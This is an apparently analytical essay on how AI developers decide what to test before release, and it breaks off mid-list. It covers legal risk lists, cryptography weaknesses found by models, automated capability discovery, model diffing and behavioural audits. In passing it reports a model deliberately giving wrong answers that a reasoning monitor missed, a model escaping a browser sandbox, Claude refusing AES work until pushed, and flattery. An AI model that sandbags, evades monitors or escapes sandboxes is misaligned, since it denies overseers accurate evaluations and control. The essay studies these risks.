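OpenAI has so far responded to the inclusion of manipulation on the legal list with a definition and a paragraph. It treats nuclear and radiological threats similarly. They come under the CBRN heading, but OpenAI repeats its earlier argument about classified knowledge and says it builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. The hacking and biology tiers largely reuse the Preparedness Framework's thresholds.

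Loss of control is better evidence that a legal list can widen what a company looks for. For this risk, OpenAI wrote tiers that cover a model's ability to deceive people and evade monitoring, for which the Preparedness Framework has no thresholds. The second tier includes a model that can reliably escape detection, even by a monitor that reads its written reasoning. OpenAI measured something close to this in GPT-6 Astra a few months later, when such a monitor missed most of the model's deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI also calls most of these tiers exploratory, but now that they are published, outsiders can ask which one a model has reached.

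A legal list also has drawbacks. A team with a fixed budget may spend it on the four named risks, which it must account for to a regulator, and do only the minimum required to find others. A category that a company includes only because the law requires it can also mislead readers, who may assume that a risk with its own heading has its own test. The text under the heading in OpenAI's document makes clear that manipulation has no test of its own, but someone who read only the table of contents would not know that.

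### The unpublished American framework

The US government has chosen a narrower scope. Under the White House's new framework, companies can voluntarily submit a frontier model for up to 30 days of government review of its hacking abilities before release. Officials briefed the major developers at a closed meeting on August 4 and do not plan to publish the framework. This description comes from the August 2026 newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, which drew on reports by Reuters and WIRED.

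According to this account, the review covers hacking but not manipulation, or even biology. Hacking is a defensible place to start, since it is unusually easy to measure and the government has its own experts. But the leading developers already test it thoroughly, so a government review gives them a useful second opinion on hacking but no reason to test domains they had left out. It could even draw effort away from other domains if a company spends the weeks before a launch preparing for the one review that might delay it.

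Companies may not feel free to decline. The Center for AI Safety notes that the US government has tried several times to restrict access to frontier models on national security grounds, first by designating a supply chain risk and then through export controls. The White House was also planning to extend the framework to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, once they reach the frontier.

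Keeping test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model on them, but secrecy about which domains the government tests is much harder to justify. Anyone can read the EU's list and argue that it omits something. The American framework isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether its scope has grown since August or what result would lead officials to object to a release. On August 3, Senate Democrats called for a detailed, public framework. Two days later the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, announced that it had filed a freedom of information request for the framework that companies had seen.

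## Cryptography in 2026: two developers find the same kind of ability

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping information secret and proving who sent it. Neither company's published list of severe dangers includes it as a separate entry, but both tested their models' ability at it before release. That makes this case look much better for them than the flattery in GPT-4o. How much better depends on why they chose to test cryptography, which they have only partly explained.

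### Why a good mathematician might break a code

People use cryptography whenever they log in to a bank, make a private call or join a Wi-Fi network. Paoletto (2026) adds in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography protects cars from hackers and helps secure city power grids. A digital signature lets a browser check that it has reached the real website. A cipher then scrambles the traffic so that only someone with the right key can read it.

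An attacker can exploit a mistake in the software that implements a cryptographic algorithm, or a mathematical weakness in the algorithm itself. A patch can usually fix a software mistake. A weakness in the algorithm leaves even perfectly written software vulnerable, and the lasting remedy is to switch to a different algorithm, which can mean replacing hardware.

Mathematical weaknesses are possible because much of cryptography relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and seem very hard in the other. A computer can multiply two very large prime numbers in an instant, but no one has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. RSA, a system that secures much of the web, depends on that difficulty. People trust RSA because decades of attempts to find a fast method have failed, but nobody has proved that none exists, and a model that is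 good at finding new mathematical ideas might find one.

### The published results and the secret ones

Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break RSA and several other common systems. Standards bodies have therefore chosen replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Some of these rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

On November 30, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company had used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical quantum attack. Shortly before the papers came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that, if the result was correct, certain structured lattice problems no longer counted as hard for a quantum computer. The algorithm runs in quasipolynomial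 time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets bigger.

An attack can be important in theory and useless in practice. For a problem of size *n* = 1,024, an exponential method might need 2ⁿ steps, a number with 309 digits. One of the simplest quasi-polynomial formulas, *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, gives 1,024¹⁰, or about 10³⁰ steps. That is far fewer, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. These figures don't describe Anthropic's algorithm, but Aaronson thought that it was also impractical, even for someone with a working quantum computer.

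On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), which breaks codes and protects government systems, urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It revealed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but it didn't name any algorithms. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported that day in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice papers.

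On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found other weaknesses "in recent months". These weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had promptly told the government and that the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards.

The two sets of results have almost opposite consequences. The lattice papers slightly weaken confidence in some of the replacements, while the unpublished findings are a reason to adopt them sooner. Outsiders can study the lattice papers but have to take the companies' word about the unpublished findings. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several guesses about which algorithms are affected, most of them pointing to elliptic curves, another system common on the web. Neither the companies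 nor the government has confirmed any of these guesses.

### How cryptography came to be tested

The companies said they tested their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time to act. Those are good reasons, but they don't explain why the companies started when they did or why they chose cryptography over other subjects.

Cryptography had been part of cybersecurity testing for some time. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o listed it among the subjects of its capture-the-flag tests, puzzles that require a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 also covered cryptography puzzles. But whoever writes such a puzzle usually plants a mistake and knows the solution, so a model could solve them all and still be unable to find a weakness that every expert had missed. Developers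 were testing cryptography well before anyone had a good test for finding such weaknesses, the ability that turned out to matter.

The fullest public account of how a company got from one to the other is Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from July 28. When the company launched Claude Mythos Preview in April, it reported that the model could find errors in nearly any software, including widely used cryptographic libraries. Those were programmers' mistakes. Researchers then set the same model to work on the algorithms themselves, and it produced two notable results:

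- It improved the best known attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The attack cut the scheme's effective key strength in half. The work took about 60 hours.
- It made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened version has seven rounds of scrambling, and the real one has ten.

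Each result cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Neither endangers anyone's data, because HAWK is only a candidate and the full AES still stands.

By this account, Anthropic came to cryptography through hacking. It was already testing for software flaws, and it moved from cryptographic software to cryptographic mathematics. It appears to have recognised the model's mathematical ability only after launch. If so, pre-release testing missed the ability when it first appeared and caught it in later models because the company had learned to look for it. OpenAI has published no comparable account, so outsiders cannot tell whether it followed the same path.

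Weak elicitation also nearly hid the ability. Claude at first refused to work seriously on AES, insisting that no improvement was possible. A researcher had to tell it repeatedly over several days to keep going and look for original ideas. A standard test with one prompt and a time limit would have recorded a failure, and the developer would have had little reason to doubt the result.

The model found its AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that if an attack runs in a few hours, anyone can check it by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the key. If an attack reduces the computation needed but still leaves too much to run, experts have to check the argument, and even a computer-checked proof depends on whether someone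 stated the theorem correctly. A company exploring a new domain this way therefore needs specialists as well as computing power.

Anthropic has since worked with academics at three universities to build CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers on which anyone can test a model. This makes the search easier to repeat. The benchmark came after the discovery, so a developer that tested only in domains with good benchmarks would not have tested cryptography.

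### Mathematics as a hint about where to look

Success in mathematics could have led the companies to cryptography. In July, Anthropic concluded that the abilities behind several mathematical results also applied to cryptography. It cited work by Google's Gemini on open problems posed by Paul Erdős, OpenAI's result on the unit distance conjecture in geometry, and its own result on the Jacobian conjecture in algebra.

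That passage comes at the end of the post and interprets the company's findings, but Anthropic doesn't say that these successes prompted the search. The Jacobian result probably didn't, since Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and announced the Jacobian result in July. Earlier progress in mathematics may still have encouraged the researchers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government, in conversations that began in the summer, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. It doesn't establish whether the companies noticed this progress before they tested cryptography or because they were testing it.

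Outsiders could see the hint either way. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, depends on "shaky math assumptions" that AI might overturn. It was harder to tell whether AI had begun to overturn them. On November 28, Cook (2026) gave a reason in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* to suspect that the companies were not withholding encryption breakthroughs. A week later, the companies confirmed that they had been withholding important findings.

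A developer could turn the hint into a routine by asking, whenever a model improves sharply at a general skill, which protections work only because that skill is rare or expensive. For mathematics, cryptography is an obvious answer, but there are others. For example, a statistics office may publish tables about small towns on the assumption that nobody will do the difficult calculations needed to work out an individual's income. A tester could give the model invented tables and see how many invented residents it identified.

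This routine would add candidates to the list with little effort, and it starts from what the model can do instead of from a harm somebody has already named. But a developer can derive hundreds of candidates from one general skill, and the AES work shows that a quick trial may wrongly rule one out. The routine also works only for abilities related to something the developer already measures, so OpenAI's mathematics scores, for example, would not have led it to test GPT-4o for flattery.

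### How much two separate findings prove

The ability probably comes with general progress, since two companies found similar weaknesses within months of each other. If it had come from something unusual in how one company trained its model, the other would probably not have got the same kind of result. Google's reported progress also supports this explanation. Other developers should therefore expect their models to gain the ability as they catch up, whether or not they test for it.

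The companies said they made their discoveries "separately", but they did not say that they had found the same weakness, or that neither knew the other was looking. Anthropic announced in July that Claude could find mathematical flaws in cryptography. OpenAI could have read the post, tried the same thing and made its own discovery, and the joint statement would still be accurate. The exact timelines would help settle whether that happened, but the companies are withholding them, along with their methods.

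It would be a bigger mistake to conclude that two companies finding the same thing means they rarely miss anything. Biologists have a method for estimating how many fish live in a lake from two separate catches, and it shows what is wrong with that conclusion:

*estimated total = (first catch × second catch) ÷ number in both*

Suppose one company finds six surprising abilities in a year, another finds five, and three are on both lists. The estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10. Together the companies have found eight, so about two remain undiscovered. If all five of the second company's discoveries were also on the first company's list, the estimated total would be 6 × 5 ÷ 5 = 6, which would suggest that none remained undiscovered.

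The method assumes that each catch is an independent sample of the whole lake. Two boats that fish the same corner will catch many of the same fish and learn nothing about the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI both test hacking intensively, follow progress in mathematics, and employ people who would think of cryptography, so they were likely to find the same ability here even if they both overlook abilities in some other domain. The public also hears about abilities only after somebody finds them, so a list of discoveries can't show how many the companies missed.

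Cryptography was an unusually favourable case in other ways. It is closely related to a domain both companies already tested, experts had studied it for decades, and some results are easy to verify. An ability without those advantages, such as a talent for quietly turning colleagues against each other, could emerge from the same general progress without either company noticing.

### Should the companies keep looking?

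The findings have started a dispute about whether companies should keep testing this ability. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reports the request but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

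The NSA is considering further rules, according to the same sources. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any important finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The case for a pause is that when a model finds a weakness in a system that millions of people use, the developer has an attack that a spy could steal, whereas a virology quiz produces only a score. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China would steal such an attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accepted the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption something of a special case.

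Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure and coordination with security agencies but opposes slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography became strong through open attempts to break it, and that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, an interest the article discloses. Soghoian, an independent security expert, similarly told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

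Goldwasser and Soghoian argue persuasively against a long pause. The weaknesses exist whether or not American companies look for them, and a company that stops looking also stops learning what its next model can do. A short pause is easier to defend, since every month of secrecy gives organisations time to replace vulnerable systems, but that benefit depends on rivals being some way behind. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

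Anthropic and OpenAI have taken a middle position, at least in public. They endorsed Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement, but they have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

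Safeguards do not replace testing, and they do not affect models from other developers. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, when, according to the source, its cryptography work was on hold. It is unclear whether that pause covers routine tests of new models as well as research.

In the July experiments, Anthropic could learn how capable its model was without producing a usable attack, because HAWK protected nobody's data and the seven-round version of AES exists only for study. Developers could keep measuring the ability with less risk by confining routine tests to targets like these and reserving work on deployed systems for a small, secure team. Some risk would remain, because a technique that works on seven rounds might one day work on ten, which is partly why researchers study weakened ciphers.

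## Automated Capability Discovery: a model that invents its own tests

Anthropic learned that a model was good at attacking ciphers only after someone there thought to have it work on them. Automated Capability Discovery (ACD) uses a model to think of what to test. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) introduced the method, which was developed at the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in Canada. A model called the scientist invents tasks, and a model called the subject attempts them. The same model can play both parts.

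The method belongs to a branch of AI research called open-ended search. An open-ended search keeps anything that differs enough from what it already has and builds on it to find more, whereas an ordinary search works towards a goal, such as the highest score in a game. Researchers have used open-ended search to design robot bodies and training environments. It seems well suited to finding blind spots because it doesn't start from a harm that somebody has already named.

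### One task through the loop

ACD keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". It then runs the same loop thousands of times. A small arithmetic puzzle that GPT-4o devised, and then failed, shows how the loop works:

1. *Look at earlier tasks.* The scientist sees one earlier task in full, including its code, and short summaries of others. Its instructions ask for something new that could reveal "surprising capabilities or failures".
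2. *Propose a task family.* A family is a short Python program containing two versions of a task, the instructions for the subject and a scoring rule. Here the subject has to start from a number and apply a list of operations. In one version the number is 5, and the operations are to add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4.
3. *Revise it.* The scientist sees how the subject does on a trial run and has up to five rounds to fix bugs, clear up ambiguities or change the difficulty.
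4. *Check that it is new.* ACD turns the task's description into a list of numbers, so that similar tasks get similar lists, and finds the five nearest tasks in the archive. GPT-4o then decides whether the proposal is "interestingly new" beside them. The arithmetic family passed.
5. *Test the subject.* The subject makes five attempts and reasons step by step before each answer. The right answer is 12, since 5 + 3 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 − 4 = 12. GPT-4o answered 10.
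6. *Score and store.* Code can check a puzzle like this one. For a short story or a legal argument, GPT-4o acts as judge. The subject needs to succeed in at least 60% of its attempts, and GPT-4o did not, so ACD stored the family as a failure.

Ten is an odd mistake, because writing the operations in a line and following the usual order of arithmetic would give 5 + 3 × 2 − 4 = 7. The puzzle is a good find in one respect, because anyone can see that the answer is wrong without trusting a model's judgement.

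### GPT-4o as its own examiner

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject for 5,000 rounds of the loop. ACD kept 1,330 task families and sorted them into 25 clusters, including recipes, poetry and contract law. According to the automatic grades, GPT-4o passed all 41 legal tasks, 70.2% of 104 puzzles and 54.8% of 31 advanced mathematics tasks.

The run cost $450, or about nine cents per proposed task, which Lu and colleagues round to ten. ACD rejected nearly three-quarters of the proposals, so each task it kept cost about 34 cents. That is still far less than paying an expert to write a question.

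People with experience of chatbots then checked a sample of the tasks and answers, and considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. That compares well with tests written by humans, although the two were checked very differently. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran an automated audit of 168 benchmarks and found significant faults in over 25.7% of the tasks. Lu and colleagues' participants had at most two minutes to decide whether a task made sense, while the audit also looked for wrong answer keys and software that didn't work properly.

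### How far to trust the grades

The automatic grades agreed with the human ones with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the answers the grader passed that were really right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the grader passed:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Suppose people judge 75 of 100 answers to be right, and the grader passes 85 answers, including 69 of those 75. Its precision is 69 ÷ 85 = 0.81, its recall is 69 ÷ 75 = 0.92, and its F1 is 0.86. But it also passes 16 of the 25 wrong answers, and a grader that passed all 100 without reading them would also have an F1 of 0.86.

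F1 is therefore a weak measure of how well a grader catches mistakes when most answers are right. That was probably the case here, since the automatic grader passed GPT-4o on about 89% of its 1,330 tasks. Lu and colleagues found that the grader leaned towards passing answers, but they call the bias slight, so it was probably better than the grader in the example.

A bigger concern is that the grader agreed with people less often on tasks they rated "very difficult". As tasks got harder, the success rate fell steeply when people judged the answers but hardly changed when the grader did. A pass from the grader is therefore least reliable on very hard tasks, where a new ability is most likely to show up.

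### A closer look at the published examples

Someone has to decide which of the 1,330 tasks matter. Lu and colleagues first asked the survey participants, who found about 37% of the tasks surprising. That would leave a developer nearly 500 to investigate. They then asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but it sometimes flagged trivial successes and missed failures the researchers considered striking. In the end, the researchers chose the examples themselves.

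Several of the researchers' chosen examples are weaker evidence for the method than they look, though these should be the best evidence for it. One is a "novel variant of Einstein's riddle" with 17 clues, which the researchers could not find online. The version in the appendix has 15 clues and appears to be the classic zebra puzzle, which has been in print for decades, so GPT-4o may have reproduced the answer from its training data.

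Another example is meant to show good spatial reasoning, but the researchers counted a wrong answer as a success. GPT-4o had to describe an object from three views. The side view showed a rectangle with a triangle on top, 5 units high in all, so the object should have a block under its pointed top. GPT-4o described a plain pyramid 3 units high, then gave its total height as 5.

In three examples with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, GPT-4o's printed answers don't match the questions. Asked for a cipher made of colour words, it used animals. Asked for a sentence in the invented language Lojban, it wrote one in Ithkuil, another invented language. Asked to design a language for the Resonants, who navigate dark water by echolocation, it designed one for the Chromavores, who communicate through the quantum states of particles.

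GPT-4o is unlikely to have made up the Chromavores unprompted. Each family contains two tasks, so the most likely explanation is that the appendix prints the instructions for one beside the answer to the other. If so, the cipher may not be a failure, although the paper presents it as a failure to follow instructions. GPT-4o encoded all 16 letters of the message correctly using its animal words. If the answers do belong to the instructions printed beside them, the grader passed two answers that ignored what the user had asked for.

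The convincing findings are small failures. Besides the arithmetic failure, GPT-4o left out the last step when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat". Developers could use results like these to improve a model, but the results would hardly change which domains they test for danger.

### The scientist shapes what turns up

Lu and colleagues also ran ACD with other pairs of models, for 5,000 generations each:

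| Scientist | Subject | Tasks kept | Share of proposals | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 26.6% | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27.9% | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 57.5% | 46 |

Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, passed only 28% of its puzzles. In one, it kept repeating the same reasoning about who smoked which brand until it ran out of space. The researchers also gave it the 1,330 tasks that GPT-4o had written for itself. It did far worse than GPT-4o on tasks with several steps, but the gap was narrower in creative writing.

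The third run is the most informative for choosing domains. GPT-4o was again the subject and still judged which tasks were new, but changing the scientist more than doubled the number of tasks kept. The count therefore depends largely on the scientist's ability to invent new tasks and doesn't show how many abilities GPT-4o has.

More than a fifth of the tasks Claude Sonnet 3.5 invented fell into clusters with "quantum" in the name, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling. But it also produced 28 tasks on designing and analysing quantum and post-quantum cryptography, without being told to consider the subject and more than a year before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their discoveries. Cryptography ranked 31st by size out of 46 clusters, and nothing in the list would have shown a developer that it was more important than its neighbours.

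### How much was left to find?

ACD kept 26.6% of GPT-4o's proposals on average. After 5,000 generations, about 20% of proposals still counted as new, so the search had slowed but was far from exhausted. At the 20% rate, another 1,000 generations would have added about 200 tasks for $90, or 45 cents each. If the rate later fell to 5%, each new task would cost $1.80.

Statisticians have a way of estimating what a search has not yet seen. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to a 1953 paper by Good, who was reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. The basic rule is:

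*chance that the next find is new ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of finds so far*

Suppose a model writes 1,000 task ideas independently, and 200 of them are the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next idea will be of a new kind is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%. This is because each of those 200 ideas would have looked new to someone who had seen only the other 999, so an idea picked at random from the 1,000 has a 20% chance of being new in this sense. The rule is exact on average if the share is taken after one more idea. As *Forking* (2026) sets out, the expected share of one-of-a-kind ideas among 1,001 equals the chance that the 1,001st is of a new kind.

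The rule estimates a probability, not the number of kinds that remain. The missing 20% could be a hundred fairly common kinds or a million very rare ones. Estimating the number takes a more elaborate version of the rule, which Li, Xin and colleagues applied to language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025). They repeatedly asked each model to name mathematical theorems, then used the ones that came up only a few times to estimate how many more it would name with a hundred times as much questioning. GPT-4o named 702 theorems and had an estimated total of 1,189. The older GPT-3.5 named more, 868, but had a lower estimated total, 1,064. If the estimates are right, a developer that counted only the theorems each model had named would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

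Li and colleagues' method doesn't apply to ACD's 20%, because it assumes independent draws from one source, whereas ACD's scientist sees earlier tasks and tries to avoid them. Repeating the whole search doesn't solve this. Lu and colleagues ran three shorter searches from different random starting points and found roughly the same spread of tasks each time. As they say, this is a sign that the method is stable, but it also suggests that the scientist keeps returning to the same kinds of tasks.

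An estimate of this kind covers only tasks the scientist might propose. If GPT-4o would never propose testing whether a model can turn colleagues against each other, the estimate leaves that task out. Someone with only GPT-4o's 1,330 tasks could have estimated how many more it would write, but could not have predicted that Claude would write tasks on subjects GPT-4o had hardly covered. Lu and colleagues sensibly recommend using several different models as scientists. This helps only as far as the models differ, and their training probably leads them to miss some of the same subjects. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) cites research by Tang and Yang which found that models propose a narrow range of research ideas that converge on the centre of the existing literature.

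### Could it find a dangerous ability?

ACD's published highlights contain nothing dangerous, and probably nothing that would have surprised experts. Lu and colleagues concede that failures like Llama's were already known in smaller models, but they call them discoveries for the GPT-4o scientist because its training data ended before Llama 3 8B came out. This shows that a scientist model can find facts that weren't in its training data, which is useful, but a developer also needs facts that its own staff don't know.

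What surprises a model is only a rough guide to what surprises people. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) used a similar open-ended search to analyse scientific data, and steered it towards results that changed a model's expectations. The model's surprise matched human judgement 67% of the time.

None of the 25 clusters in GPT-4o's test of itself was about hacking or weapons. This is weak evidence against the method, since the prompt included no request for dangerous tasks and barred the code from using the internet or reading files. A developer could request dangerous tasks and run them in a secure environment. But the more the developer steers the search towards harms it already fears, the more the method resembles testing from a list written in advance.

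ACD would also have been a poor way to catch the flattery in GPT-4o. GPT-4o passed all 61 of ACD's tasks on dialogue, emotional intelligence and social situations, but GPT-4o was also the judge. A model that tends to flatter people may not mark down a flattering answer. ACD mainly evaluates capabilities, and agents that probe a model's behaviour from written instructions are better suited to finding bad tendencies.

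### Testing a stronger model

Before a release, the new model is usually the strongest one the developer has. Lu and colleagues' experiments don't cover that situation well, because none of them had a weak scientist test a much stronger subject. GPT-4o tested itself and a much weaker model, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 tested GPT-4o, which was roughly its equal.

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had several models write 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts, then had a panel of models answer them. A model's skill at writing tests was only moderately correlated with its skill at answering them (about 0.37, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so a weaker model may still write useful tests. The share of faulty questions ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen model. Models that wrote more faulty questions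 also tended to write questions that separated strong models from weak ones less well, which suggests that many apparently hard questions were actually faulty.

A weak scientist model can test a stronger subject model if it can check answers it could not have found itself. Anyone can add up the rows of a number puzzle, and code can test whether a program runs. A weak model would find it much harder to judge a new mathematical argument or a plan for a laboratory experiment. If the subject fails, the scientist may also be unable to tell whether the task was very hard or impossible. ACD's prompt includes a warning that an earlier failure could mean either.

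*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) extended ACD's task generator at Sakana AI, a research company. The system breeds new models by combining existing ones while a scientist model keeps writing new tasks for them, and it removes any task that no model in the population can solve. That is reasonable for breeding models, because a task that none of them can solve gives no reason to prefer one over another. A developer looking for new abilities should instead keep tasks that no earlier model could solve, since a later model's first success on one could be an important warning.

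### Abilities that take days

ACD used tasks that a model can finish in a single reply, with no tools, and limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Many of the abilities developers now worry about take much longer to show. A test this short could not have revealed that GPT-6 Astra could break out of a browser's sandbox, which took it 29 hours, or that Claude Mythos Preview could attack HAWK, which took it about 60 hours.

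Longer tasks would make a broad search expensive. Each of Anthropic's two cryptographic results cost about $100,000 in computing, and 5,000 searches at that price would cost $500 million. A developer could use short tasks to pick promising domains and then spend heavily on a few of them. But a short task can also rule out a promising domain, and it would have missed Claude's attack on AES.

Test generators have started to produce longer tasks. *AutoSciBench* (October 2026) builds tasks for agents in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging. It makes them harder step by step, for example by making the agent re-examine its data. It also notes that earlier generators mostly tested plain language models rather than agents that have to gather information themselves. *EvalBuilder* (October 2026) still describes the use of language models to build benchmarks as relatively underexplored.

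### Choosing the next test

Choosing tests more carefully can also save money. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) used active learning, in which a system picks the test likely to be most informative. For the paper, OpenAI's o4-mini divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as factoring expressions, and wrote 8,529 tasks to measure them.

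The system, called ACE, places the capabilities on a map with related ones close together. It tests two at random, and a statistical model then predicts the subject's scores on the others and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. ACE then tests the capability whose result should reduce the total uncertainty most, and repeats this until the developer stops it. For example, if a model has already done well at two kinds of algebra, a geometry test would probably reduce the uncertainty more than a test of a third kind of algebra.

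The researchers solved 180 of the tasks by hand and found that the generated answers were right for 172. ACE's automatic check wrongly rejected 14 of the right answers and caught seven of the eight wrong ones. These are good results, but answers in mathematics are easy to check. Many of the tasks for each capability were also very similar.

ACE runs fewer tests based on the assumption that a model does about equally well on related skills, so it could miss blind spots. If a model were ordinary at most kinds of number theory but brilliant at one, ACE might predict an ordinary score for that one too and stop before testing it. In the published experiments, ACE also used a fixed list of 78 capabilities, though Afkanpour and colleagues plan to let it add new ones.

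Most of ACD's successors likewise start with a domain that people have chosen. In *Automating Benchmark Design*, Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) had a model adjust the settings of existing test templates to reach a chosen level of difficulty. The resulting tests missed that target by 5.3% to 13.2% on average. This method could help a developer replace a test that has become too easy for its models, but it would not reveal that the developer was testing the wrong domain.

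### Comparing a new model with an old one

A developer can also look for differences between a new model and one it already understands, a technique called model diffing. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A third model noted how each pair of answers differed, and the system grouped the notes into claims such as "Model A uses more tables". The researchers then tested these claims on 500 other prompts.

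They tried this on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. These changes are harmless, but the method found them without anyone having to suspect them in advance.

In a harder test, the researchers planted a different behaviour in each of two copies of an ordinary model, then compared the copies with the original. They trained one copy to give risky financial advice, and the method reported that it gave harmful advice, even though the difference appeared on only 3.4% of the prompts. The other copy had learned to assume that its user was a woman. The method missed this completely because the assumption never showed in the copy's answers to the prompts. Kempf and colleagues warn that they can't tell from their evaluation which real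 differences the method missed.

Other methods use more than the text of the answers. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compares the probabilities that two models assign to the words of the same text, then groups the places where one does better. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the internal workings of two models and lists features that only one of them has. Researchers can then turn a feature up or down and see what changes. In models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, they found a feature that controlled censorship in favour of the Chinese Communist Party, and it appeared in all five of their runs.

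A single comparison can produce thousands of such features, and only a few are likely to matter, so researchers again have to sort through the results. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the paper behind the tool, calls it a first step and says rigorous validation must follow. The examples are also behaviours people already knew to look for. The researchers began with the Chinese models partly because earlier work had found censorship in a DeepSeek model.

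Anthropic suggests that a tool like this might have flagged GPT-4o's flattery before release, but as of March 2026 it had not yet applied the tool to frontier models. Lu and colleagues tested only models that were already public, and they recommend using ACD to supplement existing safety tests. Of the methods developers are known to use before release, the closest to ACD is probably OpenAI's replay of real conversations, in which users choose the subjects instead of a scientist model.

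## Using AI agents to probe a new model's behaviour

Automated Capability Discovery mainly tests a model's capabilities. A model's tendencies can be harder to discover, because a habit of deceiving or flattering people may show only after several exchanges, in a situation that gives the model an opportunity. Developers now use AI agents to invent such situations and act them out. The idea goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), which used language models to write test questions about tendencies such as agreeing with whatever the user believes.

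Anthropic runs what it calls automated behavioural audits and has released two tools for them, Petri and Bloom, for anyone to use. It has included Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### One instruction through Petri

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. It uses three models: an auditor that sets up and steers the conversation, a target (the model under test), and a judge that scores the transcript. Anthropic's study of whistleblowing, in which a model reports wrongdoing without anyone asking it to, shows how the parts fit together:

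1. *Write an instruction.* A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. Here, the target works as an agent inside an invented organisation and comes across evidence of wrongdoing.
2. *Build the setting.* The auditor makes a plan, writes the target's system prompt and invents tools for it. It buries the evidence deep in a large set of notes, documents and emails.
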